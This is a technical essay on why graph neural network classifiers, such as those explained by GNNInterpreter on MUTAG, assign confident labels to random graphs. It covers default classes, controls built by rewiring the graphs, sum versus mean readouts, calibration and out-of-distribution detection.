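Each row of the table rests on a single trained network, and on MUTAG the measured accuracy varied widely between training runs. In a 2024 replication, Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, tested the released MUTAG classifier on the train-test split from Wang and Shen's notebooks and got an accuracy of 0.833, against the published 0.947. They then retrained it from five random starting points and got an average of 0.722, only a little above the score for always answering Mutagen. The standard deviation was 0.127, and the best run reached 0.944. The replication's figures are all consistent with a test set of just 18 molecules, where one molecule changes the accuracy by more than five percentage points.

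Classifiers that vary this much on real molecules could well vary on random graphs too. The replication did not repeat the random baseline on MUTAG, so these results don't show whether a retrained network would also favour Nonmutagen or would favour Mutagen instead.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues did run a random baseline on one new dataset, Reddit-Binary, where each graph represents a discussion thread, its nodes are users and its edges are replies between them. The classifier separated question-and-answer threads from general discussions with an accuracy of 0.865. Random graphs capped at 50 nodes got an average probability of 0.9887 for the Discussion class. GNNInterpreter's own graphs for that class scored almost the same, 0.989, and the replicators describe them as nearly random.

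The classifier may have responded to size, or to something correlated with size. The researchers suspected this, which is why they built the baseline. Discussion threads average 218 nodes and question-and-answer threads 641, so a 50-node graph is small for either class but closer to Discussion. Size is a less likely explanation for Wang and Shen's results, because their random graphs match the average size of each dataset, though not the number of edges.

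Wang and Shen also do not say how they assigned elements to the nodes of their random MUTAG graphs. If they drew uniformly from the seven elements, four in seven atoms would be halogens, and about 82% of the graphs would contain chlorine, bromine and fluorine together. Yuan and colleagues found that this combination always led their own MUTAG classifier to predict Nonmutagen, so the 0.932 might be due more to the unusual atoms than to how they were connected. If Wang and Shen instead drew elements in the proportions found in MUTAG, most atoms would be carbon, and the connections would be the more likely cause.

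### Controls that would separate the causes

A Gabriel graph differs from a molecule in its atoms, number of edges, rings and chemical groups. To find out which difference affects the predictions, one would start from real molecules and destroy one property at a time, without retraining the classifier.

| Control | What stays the same | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the atoms over the same wiring | Number of atoms of each element, every ring and branch | Most groups, such as the nitro group |
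| Rewire, keeping each atom's number of neighbours | Elements, number of edges, each atom's neighbour count | Many rings and groups |
| Rewire freely | Elements, number of edges | Neighbour counts as well |
| Gabriel graph with MUTAG's proportions of elements | Typical composition | The molecule's wiring and its number of edges |

Nitrobenzene shows how the first two work. Its one nitrogen and two oxygens can occupy the nine positions in 252 ways, and only one of these forms a nitro group on a ring. A shuffle therefore almost always breaks the group without changing the composition.

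The second control uses double-edge swaps. Take two edges, a–b and c–d, and replace them with a–d and c–b. In nitrobenzene, one could remove the bond between the nitrogen and an oxygen along with a bond on the far side of the ring, then attach the nitrogen to one of the freed carbons and the oxygen to the other. The nitro group is gone and the six-membered ring has become a five-membered one, but every atom has as many neighbours as before. (The result therefore still passes XGNN's valency check.)

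The test should start with molecules that the classifier labels Mutagen. If shuffling their atoms changes the label to Nonmutagen, the classifier depends on where the atoms are placed. If only free rewiring changes the label, neighbour counts matter more. Molecules already labelled Nonmutagen would be less informative, because a classifier that gives this label to anything unfamiliar would show no change. Wang and Shen's experiment addresses the same question by adding a known structure, the nitro group, to random graphs.

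*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) uses a finer scale for rewiring. Its 0k graphs keep only the numbers of nodes and edges, 1k graphs also keep each node's number of neighbours, and 2k graphs also keep how often nodes with given numbers of neighbours are joined. Classifiers trained to tell the three kinds apart, with structural measurements as node features, reached perfect accuracy. Graph networks can therefore be sensitive to such differences, though a classifier trained on molecules may not be.

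Other studies randomise the data before training. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) scrambles a chosen percentage of the node features, the edges or both. Doing the same to a trained classifier's inputs could show whether its prediction changes gradually or flips at a threshold. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) shows how easily a control can change more than intended. Its original graph stored some edges twice and the rewired one could not, so the paper compares the rewired graph with a version of the original without the duplicates.

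*No Metric to Rule Them All* reports the closest result on MUTAG. It trained classifiers on altered versions of the dataset and found that replacing the node features made no detectable difference to performance. It concludes that graph structure alone is enough for the task, but with 188 molecules, a moderate difference could easily be missed. Even if there is no difference, a network trained without useful atom labels learns to do without them, while Wang and Shen's classifier was trained with them and may depend on them. To test whether that classifier does, their random baseline would need the first control, run on the same trained network.

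Even then, a prediction that stays the same after rewiring would need careful interpretation, because the network may be unable to detect the change. *Two-Sample Testing for Random Graphs without Vertex Correspondence* (2026) rewired 5% of the edges in protein graphs. When the swaps also preserved a summary of each node's wider neighbourhood, a three-layer graph network returned exactly the same embedding for every graph as before. Any classifier that works from that embedding would therefore have given the same answer, however much the rewiring had changed the cycles.

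## Classes predicted when no evidence is found

A classifier with two classes needs to recognise only one of them. It can assign every other graph to the second class, its default class, without having learned anything about that class. Wang and Shen's MUTAG classifier put about 93% of random graphs in Nonmutagen, possibly because the graphs lacked whatever it treats as the sign of a mutagen.

### How a bias term can decide the class

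A graph classifier can have a default class, which it predicts when it finds no evidence for another. Bias terms make this possible, because they are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) pointed out in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that such defaults cause a problem when testing explanation methods. If a bias term alone decides the prediction, the classifier has used no part of the graph, so a faithful explanation should mark no part as important. But the usual test compares an explanation with the pattern that defines the class, so it would count the faithful explanation as a failure.

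A small example shows how this works. Suppose every graph in a dataset contains either a house (a square with a triangular roof, five nodes in all) or a ring of five nodes. The network has a single motif detector $h$, which is 1 if the graph contains a house and 0 if it doesn't, and its logits are

$$z_{\text{House}} = 8h, \qquad z_{\text{Cycle}} = 4$$

A graph with a house gets logits of 8 for House and 4 for Cycle, so the probability of House is 0.98. A graph with a ring gets 0 and 4, so the probability of Cycle is also 0.98. The network classifies the whole dataset correctly, but deleting the ring would not change the result. A single node, a molecule or a random graph would also get 0.98 for Cycle, as long as the detector stays at 0.

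Adding a second detector would do little to reduce the training loss. The loss depends on the difference between the two logits, and once the house detector works, a ring detector could only widen a difference that is already large enough. With more classes, a default lets the network omit a smaller share of the detectors, since a network with four classes still needs evidence for three of them. A network does not have to learn a default, and some may well detect both patterns.

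*DT+GNN* (Müller et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts one class by default. The method trains a graph network and then replaces its internal parts with decision trees, so that a person can read the rules. One of its datasets, BA-2Motifs, has 1,000 random graphs, each with either a house or a five-node ring attached. The final rule counts the nodes that an earlier layer has marked as part of a house. It predicts House if there are at least five and Cycle otherwise, so Cycle is the default. The model's test accuracy on this dataset is 1.00.

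Müller and colleagues also derive importance scores for the nodes from the trees. All the nodes of the house score highly for a House prediction, but only one node of the ring does for a Cycle prediction. They call the Cycle explanation incorrect, but by the argument about bias terms it is nearly right, because the ideal explanation would mark no nodes as important.

Their method may favour defaults, however. It prunes tree branches when doing so does not lower accuracy on held-out graphs, so it would probably remove a ring detector made redundant by the house detector. The result shows that a default is enough for perfect accuracy on this dataset, but an ordinary graph network trained on the same graphs might still use both motifs.

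The same difficulty can arise in datasets built for testing explanations. In the Infection benchmark, also by Faber and colleagues, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and the network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infection. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) scores explanation methods on this benchmark by how well they pick out the edges on the path from the infected node. A node that no infection can reach has no such path, so there is no correct edge for an explanation to find, and the network can label the node by default.

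### Adding nitro groups to random graphs

Wang and Shen suspected that their own MUTAG classifier had a default class because their explanation graph for Nonmutagen had a probability of 1 but no recognisable pattern. They call this problem the bias attribution issue, citing the 2021 paper, and they tested for it.

They generated 1,000 Gabriel graphs with 5 to 10 nodes and attached five groups of three nodes to each. They made six versions of every graph, with zero to five of the groups being nitro groups and the rest random, so all versions of a graph had the same number of nodes. The classifier scored 6,000 graphs in all.

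| Nitro groups added | Mean probability of Nonmutagen | Graphs classified as Nonmutagen, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.984 | 984 |
| 1 | 0.965 | 965 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 917 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 758 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 396 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 71 |

The two columns agree closely, which suggests that most individual predictions were confident. This is certain at the ends of the table. Among graphs without nitro groups, the 984 classified as Nonmutagen must have averaged at least 0.99 for that class, and among graphs with five, the 929 classified as Mutagen must have averaged at least 0.96 for Mutagen. In between, the mean probably falls because more graphs switch from one confident prediction to the other, not because individual predictions become less confident.

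The first nitro group switched a net of only 19 graphs, while the fourth switched 362. This is partly because the readout averages over all 20 to 25 nodes in each graph, so the three atoms of one nitro group supply only 12% to 15% of the rows in the average.

The distance to the decision boundary matters as well. Imagine a classifier that measures only $s$, the share of atoms that belong to nitro groups, and whose Mutagen logit exceeds its Nonmutagen logit by $15s - 7.5$. On graphs with 22 nodes, its probabilities for Nonmutagen would be 0.999, 0.996, 0.968, 0.796, 0.336 and 0.061 as the number of nitro groups goes from none to five. These invented weights come fairly close to the measured results. Every nitro group raises the difference between the logits by the same amount, about 2.05. But the difference starts at −7.5, and softmax turns a rise from −7.5 to −5.5 into almost no change in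 probability. (In the real network, message passing also alters the rows of the atoms near a nitro group, so the group's influence is somewhat larger than its share of the atoms.)

The classifier's readout is an average, so a nitro group counts for less in a large graph than in a small one. With a sum, each group would add the same amount to the embedding regardless of the graph's size. Wang and Shen conclude that the classifier responds to the number of nitro groups, but the size of each graph is fixed in their experiment, so the number of groups and their share of the graph rise together. Because the readout is an average, the classifier more likely responds to the share.

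The nitro group itself also may not be responsible for the change in prediction. Every added nitro group replaces a random group, so the later versions contain more oxygen and fewer random atoms. If the random groups included halogens, which Yuan and colleagues found in their explanation graphs for Nonmutagen, part of the change could come from removing evidence for Nonmutagen. A useful control would attach the same three atoms as a chain, joined to the graph through an oxygen. If the chains changed the prediction as much as the nitro groups did, the classifier would be responding to the elements rather than the motif.

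The same doubt applies to the default. The table shows that the classifier chooses Nonmutagen for random graphs without added nitro groups, but if Nonmutagen is a true default, the classifier should also choose it when the random atoms are removed. One could test graphs made only of carbon, or set all the atom features to zero so that only the network's bias terms contribute to the output. Wang and Shen report neither test. A default is still the simplest explanation of their results, and it would also account for the random baseline.

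### Why the default is Nonmutagen

This classifier appears to default to Nonmutagen when it finds no evidence, even though Mutagen is the larger class in MUTAG and the published F1 scores imply that the classifier assigns about 131 of the 188 real compounds to Mutagen.

Class frequencies affect the bias only weakly. A network that based its prediction only on these frequencies should give Mutagen a logit advantage of $\ln(125/63)$, or 0.69. Once a network uses a feature of the graph, however, its bias also has to put the boundary between the classes in the right place. In the invented classifier above, the boundary lies at $s = 0.5$, which requires a bias of −7.5. If the two classes had been equally common, the best bias would have been roughly −8.2, so the two-to-one majority shifts the bias by only about 0.7, which is far too little to reverse the default.

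The more important factor is which class has extra structure for the network to detect. Müller and colleagues also trained their readable model on MUTAG, and it uses a simple rule that is right for 89% of the compounds. The rule counts atoms with three neighbours that each have at least two neighbours of their own, and classifies a compound as mutagenic if it has four or more such atoms.

The nitrogen of a nitro group does not count, because its oxygens have no other neighbours. The carbon attached to the group counts, as does every carbon where two rings are fused. Nitrobenzene therefore has one such atom. A naphthalene (two fused rings) with one nitro group has three, and an anthracene (three fused rings) with one nitro group has five, so only the last would be classified as mutagenic. The rule resembles the term for three or more fused rings in the regression by Debnath and colleagues.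 It detects mutagens by their larger number of these atoms and classifies every other graph, including one with no edges, as nonmutagenic by default.

But this model would probably treat random graphs differently from Wang and Shen's classifier. In a Gabriel graph with 18 nodes, the average node has about three neighbours, so most of these graphs would contain at least four atoms of the required kind, and the rule would classify them as mutagenic. A random graph reveals a classifier's default only if it happens not to contain the structure that the classifier uses as evidence.

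Neither model learned its default class on MUTAG from examples, since every compound in the dataset has a ring and a nitro group. A network's prediction for a graph without them is extrapolated from compounds that have more or less of some feature, and a different training run could extrapolate differently.

The default need not be the class that researchers regard as negative. On PROTEINS, a dataset of proteins labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes, the readable model counts certain structures and predicts "enzyme" if there are not too many. A graph with none of them would be an enzyme by default. (The model is right for only about 71% of these proteins.)

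For Reddit threads, the model predicts a question-and-answer thread only if at least 25 users linked to a central user have also interacted with others, and otherwise it predicts a discussion. A similar rule would explain why the random graphs in the replication of *GNNInterpreter* scored so highly for Discussion, because a graph of at most 50 nodes is unlikely to contain 25 such users, however its nodes are connected.

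### A default among four classes

Synthetic data allow a cleaner test, because researchers can build a graph that lacks the defining motifs but is otherwise normal. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) did this in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* with a dataset called 4Shapes. Each graph starts as a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows one node at a time, with new nodes tending to link to those that already have many neighbours. The researchers then attach one or more stars, grids, lollipops or balanced trees, depending on the class. Removing these motifs from any graph leaves a plain Barabási–Albert graph.

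Their classifier has two graph convolutional layers, a sum readout and a test accuracy of 0.93. For each class, they compared the class probabilities of five examples of the true motif, without a backbone, with those of five plain Barabási–Albert graphs. The motifs received the higher probability in three classes. The plain graphs received the higher probability in Class 2, whose motif is the lollipop according to their procedure for generating the data.

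Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspected that the classifier predicts Class 2 whenever a graph lacks convincing evidence for the other three classes. To check, they gave it Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose edges are placed at random. The classifier assigned these to Class 2 with high confidence. They conclude that it effectively identifies Class 2 by the absence of the other classes' motifs.

It seems clear that the classifier does not need a lollipop to predict Class 2. The plain graphs contain everything normal for the dataset except a motif, so they are a much better test than random graphs on MUTAG. The result also shows that a classifier can have a default class without an averaging readout, since this network sums the node vectors.

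The rule itself is less certain, because the classifier might treat density as evidence for Class 2. A lollipop's head is densely connected, while stars, grids and trees have few edges for their size. Barabási–Albert and Erdős–Rényi graphs can also be dense, depending on their settings. If the classifier does use density, the random graphs would provide evidence for Class 2, and the class would not be a default.

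The plain graphs also scored low on Coverage, the researchers' measure of how many of the class's real graphs have embeddings close to an explanation graph. They take this as a sign that the plain graphs do not trigger the prediction in the way real members of the class do. But a graph with an exaggerated amount of some shared feature could also have an embedding far from those of the real ones. A long ring of nodes would help distinguish the two explanations, because it contains none of the four motifs and has very few edges. The classifier should label the ring Class 2 if that class is the default, but not if the classifier relies on density.

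### Explaining a class that no pattern triggers

An explanation graph is meant to show what the classifier responds to, but a default class may have no such features. In the house and ring example, the Cycle logit is 4 for every graph, so a search that maximises it has no gradient. GNNInterpreter's result would depend on its starting point, its penalties and the term that pulls the graph's embedding towards the class average. If the embedding encodes rings at all, that term could easily produce one. The user would see a plausible graph with a ring and a probability of 0.98, and would naturally but wrongly infer that the network predicts Cycle by detecting rings.

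A search that maximises the probability, as XGNN does, can raise it only by avoiding houses. All graphs without a house are equally good, so the search may return any of them.

A slightly different network could have a House logit of 0 for every graph and a Cycle logit of $4 - 8h$. The difference between the logits is the same as before, so every graph gets the same probabilities. But the Cycle logit now falls when a house appears, so a search that maximises it will remove houses. GNNInterpreter could therefore produce different explanation graphs for two classifiers whose predictions are identical. Similarly, we cannot tell from the probabilities on 4Shapes whether a star raises the logit for its own class or lowers the logit for Class 2.

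The Nonmutagen graph that Wang and Shen published has no oxygen. If their classifier's Nonmutagen logit falls as nitro groups accumulate, the search would have favored graphs without oxygen, and its absence is informative. A reader cannot tell this from the drawing alone, because the graph also lacks many other structures and the drawing does not show which absences mattered.

Wang and Shen nevertheless see defaults as a point in favour of model-level explanations. Citing the 2021 paper, they say that any instance-level method will fail to explain such a classifier faithfully, whereas a model-level method can explain it faithfully and also diagnose the problem. The claim about instance-level methods seems too strong. A method that is allowed to mark no nodes could give the right answer, and a counterfactual method could show that adding a house would change the prediction from Cycle to House.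 The claim does hold for methods that always highlight their highest-ranked nodes, however little those nodes matter. The explanation graph led Wang and Shen to suspect a default, but they needed another 6,000 graphs to support that diagnosis.

A rule in words, such as "Mutagen if enough of the atoms belong to nitro groups, otherwise Nonmutagen", would often explain a default class better than a graph. Pairs of graphs could illustrate the rule, for instance a random graph with three nitro groups that is classified as Nonmutagen beside the version with four that is classified as Mutagen. It would also help to print the average probability of random graphs next to any single explanation graph, since a graph that scores no higher than they do reveals nothing specific about its class. This all relies on a faithful explanation of the other class. If the classifier responds to oxygen and not to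 nitro groups, then describing Nonmutagen as everything without enough nitro groups is wrong too.

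## How readout and softmax produce near-certainty

A default class explains which label a random graph gets, but not why the classifier is so confident in it. For nearly all of Wang and Shen's random MUTAG graphs, the classifier gave one of the two classes a probability above 0.9. This probability depends on the gap between the two logits, which training and the readout can both make very large.

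### From a logit difference to a probability

With two classes, softmax reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the logit of the class minus the logit of the other class. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 3 gives about 0.95, and a difference of 7 gives about 0.999. After that the probability barely moves. For GNNInterpreter's MUTAG graphs, whose average probability rounds to 1.000, the average difference must be at least 7.6. An average difference of 80 would look exactly the same.

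A classifier's output can indicate uncertainty only by spreading probability over the classes it was trained on. Both classes stay below 0.9 only when $d$ is between −2.2 and 2.2. To be suitably uncertain about unfamiliar graphs, a classifier would have to give all of them a $d$ in this narrow range, and the usual training objective does not reward this.

That objective is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If $d$ is now the difference in favour of the correct class, the loss on one graph is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.049 at $d=3$ and 0.0009 at $d=7$ and never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training graph correctly, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every difference and lowers the loss on every graph. Training can therefore keep enlarging the logits long after it has separated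 the classes, until it ends or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) stops the growth. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes it as well known that weight decay alone reduces overconfidence.

Misclassified training graphs also limit how large the logits grow. If the wrong class's logit is 3 higher than the correct one's, the loss on that graph is 3.05, and doubling the logits raises it to 6.00. Wang and Shen's MUTAG classifier appears to get 10 of the 188 compounds wrong. If it trained on all 188 and its two logits differed by the same amount for every compound, the loss would be lowest when that amount was 2.9. The predicted class would then have a probability of 0.947, equal to the accuracy. A real network can reach a lower loss by keeping the compounds it gets wrong close to the decision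 boundary and the others far from it, so it may still be very confident about most molecules.

The loss includes only training graphs, but larger weights in the last layer affect the predictions for all graphs. A random graph with a difference of 1.5 between its two logits gets a probability of 0.82. If training triples the logits to reduce the loss on real molecules, the same random graph gets 0.989.

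### Many copies of one molecule

A readout that sums the node vectors can produce certainty by repetition alone. Let $h$ be the sum of a graph's node vectors, and suppose a single linear layer maps $h$ to logits. The logit difference is then $a + b$, where $a = w \cdot h$ is the graph's contribution, $w$ holds the layer's weights and $b$ is the bias.

Now treat $k$ copies of the graph, with no edges between them, as one large graph. Message passing cannot cross from one copy to another, so every atom keeps the vector it had before. The sum of all the vectors is $kh$, and the logit difference becomes

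$$d_k = ka + b$$

As $k$ grows, the probability tends to 1 if $a$ is positive and to 0 if $a$ is negative. With a mean readout, the sum and the number of nodes both grow by a factor of $k$, so the mean and the prediction stay the same. Copies don't change the result of a max readout either.

In the one-layer network from the first section, the oxygen column of nitrobenzene's node vectors adds up to 1.71. Suppose the last layer multiplies this sum by 0.6 and subtracts 2 to get the difference in favour of Mutagen. A second network takes the mean instead and multiplies it by 5.4, nine times the first network's weight, so that the two networks agree about a single molecule with nine atoms.

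| Copies of nitrobenzene | Logit difference (sum) | Probability of Mutagen (sum) | Probability of Mutagen (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.98 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.12 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 8.24 | 0.9997 | 0.27 |

Ten molecules of nitrobenzene are the same substance as one, so chemistry gives no reason for the rise from 0.27 to 0.9997.

Linking the copies in a chain makes little difference, because a link alters the vectors only of atoms within a few bonds of it. Each further unit in the middle of a long chain still adds a fixed amount to the sum. GNNInterpreter's penalty meant to keep its graphs connected therefore doesn't prevent this growth. Neither does the similarity term in Wang and Shen's objective, because $kh$ points in the same direction as $h$. With a sum readout, only the limits on nodes and edges would stop their search from raising the logit by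 repetition.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay's 4Shapes classifier uses a sum readout, so some of its confidence about random graphs could reflect the graphs' size. The MUTAG classifiers use a mean readout, so their confidence needs another explanation.

### How a mean can leave the training range

Adding copies does not change a mean readout, but the readout still depends on which atoms the graph contains. In the second network above, the oxygen column averages 0.19 for nitrobenzene and 0.996 for a chain of nine oxygen atoms. The chain's average gives a logit difference of 3.4 and a probability of 0.97 for Mutagen. No training molecule has an average near 0.996, so training could not correct the prediction there. The random MUTAG graphs may also have had averages outside the training range, if Wang and Shen drew their elements uniformly.

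The effect of density depends on the type of layer. Some graph networks add up the neighbours' rows without normalising the sum. In a ring of 18 identical atoms, each layer then adds three equal rows for each atom, its own and its two neighbours', so three layers with identity weights multiply every entry by 27. If all 18 atoms are joined to one another, the factor is 18 cubed, or 5,832. Taking the mean over atoms at the end does not reduce either factor.

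A graph convolutional network divides by the node degrees, so it largely avoids this growth. But density can still affect the mean embedding through the non-linear function. For example, a unit could output the amount by which an atom's nitrogen entry exceeds 0.2, or zero if it doesn't. After one layer, both oxygens in a nitro group have a nitrogen entry of 0.35, so the unit's average is above zero for every compound in MUTAG. Joining all nine atoms of nitrobenzene to one another gives each a nitrogen entry of 0.11, and the unit's average falls to zero, a value that no training molecule produces. It is unknown whether a trained MUTAG classifier contains such a unit.

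### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues proved a result about ordinary networks that closely resembles the argument about copies. It covers networks with a linear output layer that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or its variant leaky ReLU. The layers before the output can be fully connected, convolutional or residual, with average or maximum pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within region $l$, its logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$.

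The theorem assumes that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the probability of that class tends to 1.

The main step is to show that a ray from the origin through $x$ eventually enters a region and never leaves it, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the difference between any two logits has the form $\alpha a + b$, as it did for the copies. The assumption about the rows ensures that the slope $a$ is zero only for exceptional directions. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak, because if two rows were identical, the difference between two logits would be constant throughout a region.

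Softmax alone does not force this behaviour. The same paper considers radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from all the training points, these terms approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each class gets about the same probability. Suppose there are two classes, $\gamma = 1$, and the absolute differences between the two classes' weights sum to 10. By the paper's bound, each class then gets a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input at least 2.5 units from every training point.

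The theorem applies only partly to graph classifiers, because it requires multiplying the input by an arbitrarily large factor. A carbon atom's row has a 1 in the carbon column, and no atom's row has 1,000 there. Even the fractional atoms in GNNInterpreter's search have entries between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Hein and colleagues note the same limitation for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

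Graph size, however, has no fixed limit. With a sum readout, taking $k$ copies of a graph multiplies its embedding by $k$, and the layers after the readout are an ordinary ReLU network that takes this embedding as input. The theorem therefore applies to those layers, even if there are several, except in directions where the slope is zero.

Node degree can also grow without limit. In a graph convolutional layer with identity weights, a carbon atom in a plain ring keeps an entry of 1. A carbon with 100 neighbours that have no other bonds gets an entry of 7.05, and this entry grows roughly with the square root of the number of neighbours. A maximum readout would return 7.05, whereas a mean readout over the whole graph would return 0.63.

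Neither route makes the embedding grow without limit in the MUTAG classifiers, because dividing by the degrees and then taking the mean keeps it within a bound that depends on the weights but not on the size of the graph. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee high confidence for these classifiers, but it doesn't rule it out. Fooling images, for example, reach high confidence even though their pixel values stay within a fixed range.

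### Measurements on unfamiliar graphs

Researchers have measured confidence on real graphs in two ways. Calibration studies test whether confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Studies of out-of-distribution detection test whether confidence is lower for unfamiliar graphs than for familiar ones.

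*Two Birds with One Stone* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of plain graph classifiers on five datasets. For a graph convolutional network, it was 18.3% on BBBP (molecules that do or do not pass the blood-brain barrier), 19.5% on BACE (inhibitors of an enzyme) and 15.1% on Graph-SST2 (sentences turned into graphs, with different node degrees in the training and test sets). Errors this large mean the probabilities are unreliable, but ECE alone does not show whether they are too high or too low.

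On Mutagenicity, which the paper calls MUTAG, the expected calibration error (ECE) was only 3.5%. The classifier's accuracy was 79.4%, and average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at most about 83%. A graph classifier trained on mutagenicity data can thus have moderate average confidence on ordinary molecules. This doesn't show how confident it would be on random graphs, because calibration is averaged over the test data.

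*SGOOD* (Ding, Shang and colleagues, 2023) tested on eight datasets how well several scores separate ordinary test graphs from an equal number of off-distribution ones. Some of the off-distribution graphs belonged to classes absent from training, and others were molecules with a new scaffold (the core framework of rings) or a new protein target. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a random off-distribution graph is scored as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

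| Dataset | Why the graphs are off-distribution | Highest class probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | Unseen classes | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| IMDB-M | Unseen classes | 42.8 | 40.1 | 69.3 |
| IMDB-B | Unseen classes | 58.1 | 58.3 | 76.8 |
| REDDIT-12K | Unseen classes | 50.6 | 51.7 | 72.7 |
| BACE | New scaffolds | 46.3 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| BBBP | New scaffolds | 57.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
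| DrugOOD | New protein target | 52.9 | 51.1 | 66.9 |
| HIV | New scaffolds | 50.8 | 50.2 | 58.1 |

On the four molecular datasets, the highest class probability was close to useless for telling whether a graph resembled the training data. On BACE, the classifier tended to be slightly more confident about molecules with new scaffolds than about familiar ones. These results depend only on how the molecules rank by confidence, so they don't show whether the unfamiliar molecules got probabilities of 0.6 or 0.99.

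Mahalanobis distance measures how far a graph embedding lies from the class averages, relative to how much the training embeddings spread in each direction. It did better on every dataset except BBBP. Using the embedding probably helps, because it contains information that the class probabilities discard.

More recent results for embedding-based detectors are discouraging. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the embeddings of graph networks that predict properties of crystals. The tests covered 264 combinations of task, network and held-out group of materials, such as all carbides or all cubic crystals. The best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.531, where guessing gives 0.5.

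To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings, using labels that showed which materials were off-distribution. In some settings, these classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the embeddings contained the information but the detectors failed to use it. In other settings, even the trained classifiers failed, so a better detector using the same embeddings would be unlikely to help.

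Their networks predict numbers rather than classes, so the embeddings are not organised around class averages, which may have hurt the distance-based methods. The held-out crystals are real materials, and the networks' errors were larger on them than on familiar materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. A randomly wired molecule is much stranger than a new carbide and could be far easier to detect. The random baselines on MUTAG and the synthetic datasets are more direct evidence about meaningless graphs than any of these benchmarks.

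### Temperature scaling and rejection

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy for miscalibration. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) describes it as dividing all logits by a single learned number $T$. With $T = 2$, a logit difference of 7 becomes 3.5 and the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.971.

Temperature scaling can work well on ordinary test data. *GETS* (2024) reports that it reduced the ECE of a graph convolutional network from 20.5% to 3.1% on one node-classification dataset. However, the 2026 paper cites evidence that node classifiers tend to be under-confident, in which case the best temperature would raise the probabilities. Kong and colleagues tested ensembles and several Bayesian methods on whole graphs, but not temperature scaling. Averaging five networks lowered the ECE on BBBP from 18.3%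 to 15.0%.

Temperature scaling cannot solve the problem of meaningless graphs. With a sum readout, the logit difference becomes $(ka + b)/T$, which still grows without limit as $k$ increases. At $T = 2$, ten copies of nitrobenzene get a probability of 0.984 instead of 0.9997, but twenty copies get 0.9999. Hein and colleagues make the same point about their theorem.

With two classes, dividing by $T$ also preserves the order of all graphs by class probability. The graph that maximises the probability of Mutagen is the same before and after, so a search that found it would return the same explanation with a smaller number attached. Nor can the order of graphs by confidence change, so temperature alone cannot improve any of the AUROC values for highest class probability on two-class datasets. ODIN combines a temperature with a small change to the input that increases confidence, and it did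 slightly worse than the plain probability on all four molecular datasets. (GNNInterpreter would be affected in a different way. Dividing the logit by 2 has the same effect on its search as doubling the weight of the similarity term and all the penalties.)

Another score, the energy score, uses the logits before softmax discards their common level. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines it as $E = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, where higher energy counts as more unusual. Logits of 0.5 and 3.5 have an energy of −3.5, while logits of −6 and −3 have an energy of 3.0, although both pairs give the same class probabilities. In principle, the score could therefore flag a graph with the second pair. In Ding and colleagues' tests, it scored between 46% and 57% on the molecular datasets. It can also be badly wrong about copies, because if the larger logit grows with every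 copy, the energy keeps falling and the graph looks more and more ordinary.

A reject option lets the classifier return no prediction. The obvious rule, rejecting any graph whose highest class probability is below a threshold, would accept almost all of Wang and Shen's random MUTAG graphs even at a threshold of 0.9.

Rejecting uncertain predictions can still catch errors. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, studied this on molecules with new scaffolds, using decision trees on lists of molecular fragments instead of a graph network. On BBBP, they rejected the 10% of molecules on which an ensemble disagreed most. The rejected molecules had 4.8 times the usual error rate, but only a third of them were among the most novel quarter of the molecules. The ensemble disagreed mostly on molecules whose nearest training neighbours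 had conflicting labels. Once the researchers controlled for these conflicts, the correlation between disagreement and novelty was only 0.05.

A rule based on distance from the training embeddings addresses novelty more directly, but its success depends on what information the embedding retains. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, rejecting the most unusual materials achieved 14% to 37% of the improvement over random rejection that a perfect rule would.

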